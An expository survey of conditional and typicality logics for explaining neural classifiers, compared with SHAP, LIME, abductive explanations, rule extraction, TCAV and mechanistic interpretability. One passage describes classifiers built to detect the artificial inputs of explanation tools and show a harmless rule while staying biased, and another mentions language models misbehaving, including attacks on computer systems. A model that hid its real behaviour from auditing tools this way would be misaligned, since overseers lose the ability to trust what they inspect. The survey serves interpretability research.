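Few networks satisfy a given set of statements exactly, so the framework also includes fidelity measures, which equal 1 only if a network satisfies every statement. One measure distinguishes near misses from complete failures by subtracting from 1 the distance between a statement's actual degree and the required range. In the four-emotion experiment, T(happiness) ⊑ au12 ≥ 3/5 failed because its degree was 2/5, which gives a fidelity of 0.8.

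Odense and d'Avila Garcez also prove that if a loop-free network computes a yes-or-no function defined by a sentence S, it encodes "the answer is yes exactly when S". So the robot network that classified every robot correctly encodes its rule without exceptions, if outputs above some cutoff count as "yes". Typicality is useful when no short sentence fits exactly, as with the robot network trained on some wrong labels. The theorem also covers transformers, the networks behind current language models, because earlier work showed that sentences with a quantifier for "more than half" can describe what they compute, though such a sentence may be far too long to read.

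### States, inputs and learning

| Reading | "If A, then normally B" is true when | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Balkenius and Gärdenfors | the network settles in a state that satisfies B while A is held fixed | networks that always settle |
| Leitgeb | holding the units in A on activates the units in B | binary, without loops |
| Pinkas | B holds in all the lowest-energy states where A holds | symmetric |
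| Kisby and colleagues | Leitgeb's condition holds, before or after an update | binary, without loops |
| Typicality, for concepts or arguments | B holds, to the required degree, in the states where A has its highest degree | perceptrons with activations from 0 to 1 |

The readings by Balkenius and Gärdenfors and by Pinkas describe the states a network settles into. They suit networks that complete partial patterns better than they suit classifiers. An argument graph also describes one state at a time unless it is combined with typicality. Leitgeb's conditionals describe a network's behaviour over inputs, but each one concerns a single input pattern. Only the logic of Hebbian learning describes how such conditionals change during training.

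Typicality inclusions also describe behaviour over inputs, but they compare many inputs at once. They can therefore start from an output, as in "typical happy faces smile", and describe what a classifier's clearest cases have in common. But the comparison also makes their truth depend on the choice of domain, a problem that Leitgeb's conditionals avoid by specifying the whole input.

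## Comparison with other ways of explaining a classifier

Engineers usually explain a classifier by computing an importance score for each input, looking for a small change that would reverse a decision, or fitting a simpler model to the network's outputs. Few use a logic. For the same network, the results of these methods can seem to contradict one another and the typicality inclusions, mostly because each method explains something different about the network.

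### One face, four explanations

The happy unit, with weight +4 on smile, −3 on frown and a bias of −1, is small enough to explain by hand in several ways. Suppose it classes a face as happy when its activation is at least 0.5, which means its weighted sum is at least 0. Face a has a full smile and no frown, so its sum is 4 − 1 = 3 and the unit classes it as happy.

| Method | Explanation |
|---|---|
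| Importance scores (SHAP) | smile +1.5, frown +1.5 |
| Abductive explanation | smile = 1 is enough |
| Counterfactual | with smile below 0.25, the face would not count as happy |
| Typicality inclusion | typical happy faces smile |

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, compares an input with a baseline and divides the difference in output among the features. Here the baseline is the four faces a to d, whose average sum is 0. Their average smile is 0.625 and their average frown is 0.5. Face a's smile is 0.375 above average, which adds 4 × 0.375 = 1.5 to the sum. Its frown is 0.5 below average, which adds another 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

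An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the class. A full smile guarantees that the face counts as happy, because even a full frown only lowers the sum to 0. The absence of a frown is not enough, because a blank face has a sum of −1.

A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby input with a different class. If only the smile value of face a changes, its sum becomes negative, and its class changes, once smile drops below 0.25. Whether a closer input has a different class depends on how the user measures distance. If distance is the total change in both features, there is no closer one. If it is straight-line distance, the nearest one lies just beyond smile 0.52 and frown 0.36.

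These explanations treat the frown differently. SHAP attributes as much to the absence of a frown as to the smile, while the abductive explanation leaves it out. The conditional logic has a separate statement for it, "typical happy faces do not frown", which holds to degree 1. These results are consistent, because the absence of a frown raised the sum for face a and helps make a face a clear case for the unit, but the decision did not depend on it.

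The abductive explanation and the typicality inclusion also differ in direction. "Smile = 1 is enough" goes from a feature to the class, so it helps someone who sees a face and wants to predict the decision. "Typical happy faces smile" goes from the class to a feature, so it helps someone who wants to know what the network's clearest cases look like. Neither kind of statement implies the other. In the earlier robot problem, a red jacket is enough for membership of the class, but some typical members have no red jacket. Typical happy faces do not frown, but a face can lack a frown without being classified as happy.

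Typicality inclusions with the feature on the left can express some sufficient reasons. Over all possible inputs, the typical smiling faces are exactly those with smile = 1, so T(smile) ⊑ happy ≥ 0.5 means that smile = 1 is enough for a face to count as happy. This works only for the highest or lowest value of a feature. Face b, with half a smile and no frown, counts as happy because of both values together, but T cannot pick out the faces whose smile is exactly 0.5.

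### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin presented in 2016, explains a single prediction by approximating the network near the input. It creates variants of the input, runs the network on them, and fits a simple model to the results, giving closer variants more weight. The simple model is usually a weighted sum of a few features, and its coefficients are the explanation.

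Explanations fitted to the neighbourhood of an input depend on where that input lies. Very close to face a, the happy unit's activation rises by about 0.18 per unit of smile and falls by about 0.14 per unit of frown. Around face c, which has both a smile and a frown, the figures are 1.0 and 0.75, because the logistic function is steepest there. Someone comparing the two explanations might think that the unit relies more on smiling for face c, although its weights are the same. The explanations also depend on the width of the neighbourhood, and no width is correct for every purpose.

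SHAP uses a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the expected output when the features in the set S have the values of the input and the others vary. With n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S))

where the sum covers all sets S that do not contain i. This is the feature's average contribution over all orders in which one could add the features. The number of sets doubles with each feature, so the software usually estimates the scores.

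"The others vary" can mean different things. The scores of +1.5 come from combining each feature's value with all four baseline values of the other feature. Averaging only over the baseline faces that share the fixed value gives 1.25 for smile and 1.75 for frown. In this small set, the faces without a frown also smile more, so the score for the absence of a frown includes some of the effect of smiling.

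LIME and SHAP run the network on artificial inputs. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building biased classifiers that switch to a harmless rule when an input looks artificial. The explanations then described the harmless rule, even though the classifiers were still biased on real inputs.

### The dispute over SHAP

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and co-authors object to using Shapley values as feature scores, even when the values are computed exactly. They call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation of the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reported functions for which an irrelevant feature has a nonzero score, a relevant feature has a score of zero, or an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gave a simpler argument for the same conclusion.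 The first examples came from enumerating whole functions, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) says "does not scale beyond a few features".

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |

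The input to explain is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, and its output is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees this output whatever the value of x₂. But if all four inputs are equally likely, x₁ has a SHAP score of 0 and x₂ has a score of 1/4.

The zero comes from two contributions that cancel. The average output over all inputs is 3/4. Fixing x₁ first raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4. Fixing x₂ first raises it to 5/4, and fixing x₁ then lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. Létoffé and colleagues show that the same cancellation can happen with continuous functions, so it does not depend on the jumps in this table.

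Whether the happy unit is another example depends on which output SHAP explains and which baseline it uses. Frown is irrelevant to the classification of face a, and its score of +1.5 is for the weighted sum, which a frown does change. If SHAP explains the class instead, coded as 1 for happy and 0 otherwise, the four baseline faces give smile a score of 0.25 and frown a score of 0, which agrees with the abductive explanation. If the baseline is all possible inputs, equally likely, smile scores 0.44 and frown scores 0.19, so the irrelevant feature has a positive score again.

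Other researchers have defended SHAP, acknowledging its limitations but pointing to its use in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity does not establish rigour, and that the most significant conclusions based on SHAP should be reassessed.

Another defence is that the scores correctly measure how features affect the expected output. In the table, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, and the score of 1/4 reflects this. SHAP's definition does not require a score to be zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant; the critics introduced that requirement. This defence justifies the calculation, but not how people usually interpret the scores. Most people would take a score of 0 for x₁ to mean that it did not matter, even though it alone guaranteed the output.

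In *The Explanation Game*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) keep the Shapley value formula but redefine v(S). In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For face a, this definition gives smile a score of 1 and frown a score of 0.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with software that computes the corrected scores on eleven data sets. They measured how closely the two rankings of the top five features agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.00 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for iris flowers, but the high iris figure means little because that data set has only four features. They describe the result as "essentially no correlation", which fits the larger data sets better than the smallest ones. The two scores differ, but the comparison cannot show which is more useful,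 because the corrected score was designed to satisfy the critics' criterion.

For complex models, their software tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, which causes a problem that also arises with typicality. Among the four faces, only a and b have no frown, and both count as happy. "No frown" is therefore also sufficient on this sample, and the corrected scores become 0.5 each. Adding one blank face to the sample would restore the scores of 1 and 0.

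### Formal explanations and their cost

Abductive explanations are attractive because they come with a proof. Their counterparts, contrastive explanations, are minimal sets of features that can change the class when only those features vary. Face b has half a smile and no frown. Lowering the smile or raising the frown can change its class, and either change alone is enough, so each feature is a contrastive explanation by itself and the only abductive explanation contains both. In general, an abductive explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive one, because otherwise varying the features outside the abductive explanation could still change the class.

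To find an abductive explanation, a program starts with all features fixed and tries to release them one at a time. A feature stays released if a verifier proves the class still cannot change. For face a, the program can release frown but not smile. The order of the attempts can affect which explanation the program finds, and that explanation may not be the smallest possible.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) explains why this takes a lot of computation for real networks. Each test is an NP-complete problem, and the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of features. The emotion networks would need 17 tests per face, but a 50 × 50 pixel image needs 2,500.

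Researchers have found several ways to reduce the cost:

- *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges units that behave similarly, in such a way that a set of features proved sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. The argument graphs that merge similar units lack this guarantee.
- *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) needs only one test to produce a different type of explanation. Its running time grows faster with the depth of the network than that of VeriX, an established program that tests one feature at a time.
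- Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, calculate bounds on the network's output to discard irrelevant features without trying them in a particular order. On medium-sized to large networks, they obtained smaller explanations than an improved version of VeriX, in less time.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) says that the verification queries needed for provable explanations "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". Its own method needs far fewer queries, and each takes less computation, but it works only for networks that process each feature separately and add up the results.

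Programs of this kind often let the released features vary only within a limited distance of their original values. This makes proofs easier but changes their meaning. For example, half a smile is enough to guarantee the class if the frown on face b can rise to at most 0.3, but not without that limit.

Proving a typicality inclusion is harder in principle than proving an abductive explanation, because the solver also has to find the highest degree that any input reaches. But one inclusion describes a whole class, while each of the 1,194 test images would need its own abductive explanation. A collection of abductive explanations would, however, cover borderline faces, which typicality inclusions leave out.

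### Logics of classifiers

Xinghan Liu and Emiliano Lorini express several of these kinds of explanation in a single logic in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (2023). Their models consist of inputs with yes-or-no features and a function that assigns a class to each input. For every set X of features, the language has an operator [X], where [X]φ means that φ holds for every input that has the same values as the current one on the features in X.

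If smile and frown are either fully present or absent, the happy unit classifies a face as happy exactly when it smiles. At face a, "[smile] happy" is true because both faces with a smile count as happy. "[frown] happy" is false because the blank face does not count as happy. Smile alone is therefore an abductive explanation.

The logic can also express counterfactuals of the kind that Lewis studied, with inputs in place of possible worlds. The closest inputs are those that differ in the fewest features. For face a:

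- "If this face did not smile, it would not count as happy" is true. The closest face without a smile is the blank one, which does not count as happy.
- "If this face frowned, it would not count as happy" is false. The closest face with a frown still smiles and still counts as happy.

Liu and Lorini's ordering starts from a particular input, as Lewis's started from the actual world, whereas the preference relation for "happy" ranks all faces by how happy they are, whichever face one wants to explain. Liu and Lorini's logic therefore provides the counterfactual explanations that Alviano and colleagues left for future work. But it has no degrees of membership, so it cannot distinguish a typical happy face from a borderline one.

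Liu and Lorini also give complete sets of rules for reasoning about all classifiers of this kind. Their logic, like the typicality logic, can only test statements that someone supplies.

### Extracting rules

Rule extraction does produce its own statements. Artur d'Avila Garcez, Krysia Broda and Dov Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, use the signs of the weights to avoid testing every combination of inputs. For the happy unit with yes-or-no features, removing a frown can only raise the sum, and so can adding a smile. Two tests are then enough:

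1. A face with both a smile and a frown counts as happy, so a face with only a smile must too.
2. A face with neither does not count as happy, so a face with only a frown can't either.

The resulting rule is "happy if smile". With the cut-off at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the first test fails, and the rule becomes "happy if smile and not frown". As in logic programming, "not frown" holds unless there is reason to believe that the face frowns, so "happy" no longer follows once a frown is known. The exception is written into the rule, whereas a typicality inclusion allows exceptions without listing them.

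D'Avila Garcez and colleagues prove that the method finds all the rules and no false ones in networks where the signs of the weights order the inputs consistently. In other networks, a feature can raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. For these networks, the method extracts rules from parts of the network and combines them. The resulting rules are still correct, but the method may miss some.

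Other methods accept some errors in exchange for short rules. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, tested this approach on networks that predict which of two recipes a person prefers. They surveyed 54 people, each of whom ranked 21 recipes from a collection of 100, which gave 210 pairs per person. Pairs where the person's preference was uncertain had a third label. They trained one network per person, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and explained the ten most accurate.

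The explanations came from ILASP, a program for inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples, in this case the network's own answers. ILASP learned up to five "weak constraints", each of which raises or lowers the penalty on recipes with a certain feature, and the recipe with the lower penalty is preferred. One set favoured vegetables, meat and difficult recipes, and counted against stewing and against dairy products in first courses. Such a set resembles the weighted conditionals for a concept, but its weights are fitted to the network's answers rather than taken from the network's connections.

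The main measure was fidelity, the share of test pairs for which the rules and the network agree. The table shows results for rules meant to cover all recipes. The third and fourth columns show results after principal component analysis, a method for compressing data, reduced the number of features.

| Training pairs | All features | Less important features removed | Features combined into 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
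| 45 | 66.6%, 72 s | 68.2%, 64 s | 70.2%, 5 s |
| 105 | 71.6%, 6,102 s | 73.7%, 971 s | 72.4%, 13 s |
| 190 | 65.0%, 22,211 s | 65.8%, 6,802 s | 69.3%, 25 s |

More examples did not always help. Fossemò and colleagues suspect this is because the set of 190 pairs happened to resemble the networks' training data less than the set of 105 did. Combining the features saved the most time but produced fewer constraints, and these were a worse match for the tastes people stated in the survey.

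They also used ILASP to explain single decisions, using random variations of a pair of recipes. Fidelity was about 65% with large variations and reached 98% with very small ones. High fidelity is easier to reach with very small variations, because the network gives almost the same answer to every pair in such a small region. The rules shrank to about one constraint on average. In 5–10% of cases ILASP returned no constraints, and the averages exclude these cases.

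It is risky to infer what a network does from rules that disagree with it on at least a quarter of pairs. A typicality inclusion checked on data avoids this problem, since it is true of every typical case in the data. However, ILASP found its constraints without help, while the statements about faces came from the psychologists' table and the researchers. One could combine the two methods by having a program like ILASP propose inclusions and then checking each one.

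### Concepts without named inputs

The methods so far produce readable results only if the inputs have readable names, which raw pixels lack. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim et al., 2018) addresses this with a method called TCAV. The user collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and random images that do not. A simple classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations in one hidden layer, which gives a direction for "stripes" in that layer. For a class such as zebras, TCAV then reports the share of zebra images whose "zebra" score would rise if their activations moved slightly in this direction.

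For the happy unit, a small increase in smile raises the sum for every face, so smile would score 100%, while frown would score 0%. Like a typicality inclusion, the score starts from a class, but it covers all the members of the class and measures how the output responds to a change. It does not measure whether the members show the concept, so a class could be sensitive to stripes even if few of its images contained any.

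The direction depends on the example images. If all the pictures of stripes also show grass, the direction may represent grass as well. Kim and colleagues repeat the test with random images in place of the concept images, which filters out meaningless directions but not directions that mix two concepts.

Concept directions could extend the typicality approach to networks with raw inputs. The classifier for "raised lip corner" can output a number between 0 and 1 for each image, and these numbers could form a column in the table of activations. An inclusion that used this column would be only as reliable as the classifier, much as the results for emotions depend on OpenFace.

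### Mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the internal parts of a network that produce its behaviour, and test their answers by changing those parts. Most of this work now concerns large language models. It is relevant to conditional logic because the weighted conditionals need a name for every unit and because typicality relies on the strongest activations.

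For years, many researchers considered single units unsuitable for naming because one unit often responds to unrelated things. Several studies from late 2026 reach more optimistic conclusions. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata examines separately what drives a unit strongly up and what drives it strongly down. He estimates that in one language model, roughly 90% of these extremes have one main function and 2–4% are not yet understood, though the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts.

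*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in a language model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also wrote short descriptions of units, which another model used to distinguish passages that activate a unit from random text with 95% accuracy. The small increase in error supports focusing on strong activations, since they have most of the influence on the output. But weaker activations may still mean something different, as with the tennis-ball feature.

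A unit may also be better described by its effect on the output than by the inputs it responds to. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a unit that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings. One prompt concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the other asks who wrote a Gospel. They report that a unit contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A preferential interpretation records only activations, so it would not show the connection between the two prompts unless someone added a column for the effect on the output.

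In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the activity of a whole layer in ordinary sentences and another to rebuild that activity from the description. Nobody has to supply concept names or candidate statements. When an early version of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had represented the user as a native Russian speaker. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

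Such descriptions often get the general theme right but invent details, such as a particular king in a text about a dynasty. To test one description causally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a model that was about to complete a rhyme, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of its activations, and applied the resulting change to the activations themselves. The intervention worked about half the time. Unlike these descriptions, a typicality inclusion has a precise meaning and a definite truth value, but it can contain only terms that someone has supplied.

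Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). That team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

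Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less, and the team has to investigate real misbehaviour, including attacks on computer systems. The incompleteness of typicality inclusions looks less like a defect given that these teams also settle for answers to particular questions. But they ask why a language model acted as it did, while typicality has been tested only on small classifiers with named inputs.

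### The methods side by side

| Method | What it describes | Guarantee | Main cost | Where the names come from | Causal content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | one decision | SHAP scores add up to the difference from the baseline; LIME has none | many runs of the network | the inputs | average or local effect of changing inputs |
| Abductive explanation | one decision | proof, often within a limited region | about one hard query per feature | the inputs | the other features cannot change the class |
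| Counterfactual | one decision | the changed input has another class | a search for a close input | the inputs | effect of one particular change |
| Extracted rules | one region or all inputs | proof or measured fidelity | a search through possible rules | the inputs | depends on whether there is a proof |
| TCAV | one class | statistical test | collecting example images | example images | sensitivity to a small change |
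| Mechanistic methods | parts of a network | experimental evidence | extensive analysis for each model | researchers or other models | tested by intervening |
| Typicality, checked on data | typical cases in a data set | exact for those data | one pass over the activations | every unit in the statement | none |
| Typicality, derived from weights | typical cases among all inputs | proof for the rounded network | a search that may not finish | every unit in the statement | which values the top degree requires |

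Checking typicality on data takes little computation, but it provides the least causal information of the methods in the table. A counterfactual or abductive explanation is better for explaining a refused loan to an applicant, because the applicant is asking about one decision. Typicality inclusions are more suitable for reviewing what a classifier has learned about a category, particularly when an expert can compare the result with existing knowledge.

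### How people understand rules with exceptions

None of the group's experiments asked anyone to read or use typicality inclusions, so they don't show whether people understand them correctly. Fossemò and colleagues likewise argue that ILASP's rules are easy for non-experts to understand, but leave testing this with users to future work. Their survey measured people's food preferences, not their understanding of the rules.

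In 2005, the psychologists Niki Pfeifer and Gernot Kleiter reported four experiments on three of the KLM postulates: "and", "or" and left logical equivalence. Participants received premises with probabilities attached and estimated the conclusion's probability. Their estimates agreed fairly well with the limits that the postulates imply. This suggests that people can draw the simpler inferences, at least when the statements come with probabilities.

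The form of the rules also affects how easily people understand them. In a user study, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec (2016) compared classifiers written as separate if-then rules with classifiers written as ordered lists, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. People answered questions about the separate rules faster and more accurately. An ordered list handles exceptions by position, so readers have to remember the earlier rules. Typicality inclusions avoid this problem because readers can understand each one on its own.

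The wording of an explanation may also mislead readers about how many cases it covers. Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman (2010) studied sentences such as "Lorches have purple feathers", about an invented animal. Participants who read the sentence assumed that nearly all lorches had purple feathers, but participants often accepted it as true when told that only 10% or 30% of lorches had them.

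In the emotion experiment, "Typical happy faces have raised lip corners" describes the 255 images with a happiness output above 0.9, but a reader could easily make the same mistake and take it to cover nearly every face that the network classes as happy. A user study could test this by showing people the statement with and without the number of images it covers, and asking them to predict the network's decisions on new faces.

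## Combining a network's conditionals with stated knowledge

A psychologist who learns what a network's typical happy faces look like may have knowledge about faces that its weights do not reflect, such as which muscle movements cannot occur together. Bartoli and colleagues propose reasoning with both in one conditional logic, as a step towards neuro-symbolic integration, the combination of neural networks with explicit reasoning. A single knowledge base would then contain:

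- the network's weighted conditionals, such as "typical happy faces smile, +4";
- an expert's defaults, which are typicality inclusions with weights that a person chooses;
- strict axioms, such as "no face both smiles and frowns", and facts about named individuals.

The translation by Giordano and Theseider Dupré produces only weighted conditionals, so the axioms and facts always come from people.

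### What a strict axiom changes

In the programs by Alviano and colleagues, a strict axiom becomes a constraint that discards every combination of degrees that violates it. The solver then looks for the typical cases among the remaining combinations. The axiom does not enter any unit's weighted sum.

For example, the happy unit has weight +4 on smile, −3 on frown and a bias of −1. Over all possible inputs, "typical frowning faces are not happy" has degree 0.5, because every face with a full frown is a typical frowning face, including face c, which also smiles fully and has an activation of 0.5. If an expert adds the axiom that no face both smiles and frowns, this rules out face c. The only remaining face with a full frown has no smile, so the degree of the statement rises to 0.98.

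Adding the axiom does not change the network. If a camera records a face that mixes a smile and a frown, the unit still gives it 0.5. The stronger statement is true only of inputs the axiom allows, as with the assumptions about muscles in the happiness-only experiment.

An axiom can also make a typicality inclusion false. Suppose someone wrongly adds "every smile comes with a frown at least as strong". This rules out the plain smile, so face c becomes the typical happy face, and the degree of "typical happy faces do not frown" drops from 1 to 0. This can happen only when an axiom removes all the typical cases of a concept. If at least one remains, the highest degree stays the same, so the new typical cases are a subset of the old ones and every statement about them is at least as true as before. An axiom can never lower the degree of a strict inclusion, because it only removes possible counterexamples.

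The absence of a counterexample from the data is weak support for an axiom that rules it out. Bartoli and colleagues tested a small happiness network with 17 yes-or-no inputs, which allow 131,072 combinations. Of these, 1,446 were typical happy faces, and only four of those had neither raised cheeks nor raised lip corners. None of the four occurred in the data. An axiom that excluded them would make "typical happy faces have raised cheeks or raised lip corners" provable. But a few thousand images can contain only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so a real face might still produce one of the four.

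### When the expert and the network disagree

An axiom about muscles only restricts the inputs, but an axiom about emotions can contradict the network. Suppose an expert adds "frowning faces are not happy" as a strict inclusion with a minimum degree of 0.9. The happy unit violates this axiom for face c and for every other full frown with a smile above about 0.45. The solver discards these faces, so the axiom holds for all the faces that remain. Someone who reads only the conclusions will therefore not see that the network violates the axiom.

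A fact about an individual causes a more drastic failure. Suppose the expert states that Anna frowns fully and is happy to degree at least 0.9. The happy unit never exceeds 0.5 with a full frown, so no φ-coherent model can contain Anna. Every model must contain her because the knowledge base names her, so there are no models and every statement follows. The algorithm by Alviano and colleagues then finds no typical cases and answers "true" to any question of the form "Are typical Cs Ds, to at least this degree?". A single wrong label can therefore make both "typical happy faces smile" and "typical happy faces do not smile" appear proved. Users should check that the combined knowledge base has a model before they trust any answer.

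An expert default also changes the sum. If the expert adds "typical happy faces show their teeth, +2", the sum for a face with half a smile and visible teeth rises from 1 to 3, and its degree of happiness rises from 0.73 to 0.95. The knowledge base now describes a network that has an extra connection and that nobody has trained or tested. The expert also has to choose a weight on the scale that training happened to produce. A weight of +50, like those in the example about birds, would outweigh everything the network had learned about happiness.

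It would be safer to give the expert's concept its own name. Suppose "expert-happy" has the same conditionals as "happy", except that a frown counts −6 instead of −3. The two concepts can then coexist, and the solver can compare them. Face c is happy to degree 0.5 but expert-happy only to degree 0.05. The inclusion "typical happy faces are expert-happy" still holds to degree 1, because the plain smile is the clearest case of both. This inclusion doesn't cover the mixed faces where the two concepts differ, so finding the disagreement requires a strict inclusion or a direct comparison of the degrees.

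Whether the network's conditionals or the expert's knowledge should take priority in a conflict depends on what the knowledge base is for. Someone auditing the network needs to see the disagreement, so they should treat the expert's claim as a statement to test and report its counterexamples. Someone making decisions about faces may prefer the expert's rule, but should then apply it to the network's outputs as well, so that the proofs describe the system in use.

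The counterexamples could also serve as new training examples, but Bartoli and colleagues do not describe this step. They aim to describe a network after training and explicitly leave the learning process aside. The group's two later extensions, one for answer set programs and one for time, do not feed corrections back to a network either.

### Conditional answer set programming

*A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* separates strict from defeasible knowledge. An answer set program contains the strict rules, and its solutions are the possible situations. A list of weighted conditionals ranks these situations but cannot remove any.

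In the main example, a couple, Mary and Bob, are planning a Saturday evening. They have children, so they can both go out only if their babysitter Ada stays at home, and they only have pizza together. Weighted conditionals describe a happy Saturday for each of them. Mary's weights are +40 for the cinema, +20 for pizza and −10 for staying at home. Bob's weights for the same three are +10, +40 and −30. For "Mary and Bob are both happy", the framework takes the lower of the two sums.

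| Evening | Mary | Bob | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have pizza | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Both go to the cinema | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Mary goes to the cinema, Bob stays at home | 40 | −30 | −30 |

When Bob and Mary are both happy, they typically have pizza. Such an evening is also a typical happy evening for Bob, but not for Mary, who typically spends her happy evenings at the cinema. The language can express these comparisons because the typicality operator can appear on either side of an implication.

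This is the most developed of the extensions. The paper proves that the framework's conclusions satisfy the six KLM postulates, and anyone can run the solver in a web browser. But all its examples are written by hand, and none involves a neural network. Its propositions can only be true or false, so it cannot represent a hidden unit passing an activation of 0.73 to the next layer. The framework could rank faces by the happy unit's weights if smile and frown were yes-or-no features, but reproducing a deeper network would require a many-valued version.

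### Networks that change over time

A network's conditionals change whenever training changes its weights. *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* adds the operators "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" to describe these changes. A history is a sequence of preferential interpretations, one for each point in time, and the typical cases of a concept can differ from one point to the next.

Suppose the happy unit starts training with weight +1 on both smile and frown and a bias of −1. Its typical happy face then has a full smile and a full frown, so "typical happy faces do not frown" has degree 0. By the end of training, the weights are +4 on smile and −3 on frown, and the statement has degree 1. "Eventually, typical happy faces do not frown" is true of this training history, while "Always, typical happy faces do not frown" is false. For simple statements like these, one could run the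 existing check on saved versions of the network.

Statements can combine time and typicality in other ways, as in "typical professors teach until they retire". The paper reports no experiments. An algorithm can decide satisfiability when there are only two truth values and finitely many preference relations, but the paper leaves the many-valued cases and a solver to future work. The logic only describes a sequence of networks and, unlike the logic of Hebbian learning, has no operator for predicting what a given training example will change.

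Bartoli and colleagues also suggest learning the weights of a knowledge base from data, but don't describe a method. In one sense, training a perceptron already does this, because it sets the weights of the perceptron's conditionals. The suggestion is more interesting for a knowledge base in which every concept has a readable name. For example, one could connect happiness directly to the 17 action units and fit the weights to labelled photographs. With the logistic function, this is logistic regression, a standard statistical technique. The resulting knowledge base would have 18 readable conditionals, including one for the bias, compared with 2,201 in the happiness network, but it would probably be less accurate. An expert could also fix some of the weights and let the data determine the others.

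### Putting the rules into training

Other researchers use rules before or during training, which changes the network itself. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's KBANN turned rules into a network's initial connections and weights, then trained the network on data. The rule "happy if smile and not frown" could become a unit with weight +4 on smile, −4 on frown and a bias of −2. This unit outputs 0.88 for a smile alone and 0.12 for a smile with a frown, and training can then adjust the weights and bias. CILP, which Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha published in 1999, does the same for logic programs, with one hidden unit per rule. Both methods translate rules into a network, the reverse of the Italian group's translation.

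Logic Tensor Networks, introduced in 2016, put rules into the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Neural networks compute the degrees of the concepts, fuzzy operations combine these into a degree for each rule, and a low degree adds to the loss. The rule "frowning faces are not happy" would push the activation for face c down from 0.5. But training must also fit the labels in the data, so the finished network may still violate the rule. Whether it encodes the rule, in Odense and d'Avila Garcez's sense, must be checked separately.

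*Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (Mota, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to video. In football, a successful pass requires a kick followed by a teammate gaining control of the ball before any opponent does. The system represents the kick and the reception as intervals with fuzzy ends. It then checks for opponents frame by frame, but only between these two events. The paper illustrates the method with constructed examples and leaves the experiments, on football and autonomous driving, to a companion paper.

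Mota and colleagues also describe a conflict between logic and training. Gödel's "and" takes the lower of the two degrees, so if a is 0.4 and b is 0.8, a small change in b has no effect and training adjusts only a. Multiplying the degrees lets training adjust both, but it causes numerical problems near 0 and 1. Logic Tensor Networks avoid these problems by shifting the degrees slightly, but then "a and true" no longer has exactly the degree of a. The choice of operation matters when training a network on typicality inclusions, because the product, unlike Gödel's operations, violates some of the KLM postulates.

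In *Thinking, Fast and Not So Slowly*, Skryagin, Ochs and colleagues (2024) translate an answer set program into a graph, called an answer set network, on which a graphics processor can test many candidate solutions at once. They used these networks to train the 2023 language model Llama 2 7B on the family relations of 797 celebrities. Language models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Each celebrity's training data contained only one direction, such as parent to child, and the logic program derived the other.

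| Training | Accuracy, easier direction | Accuracy, harder direction | Time to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 72.8% | 60–80 minutes |
| With answer set networks | 90.9% | 82.2% | 28 minutes |

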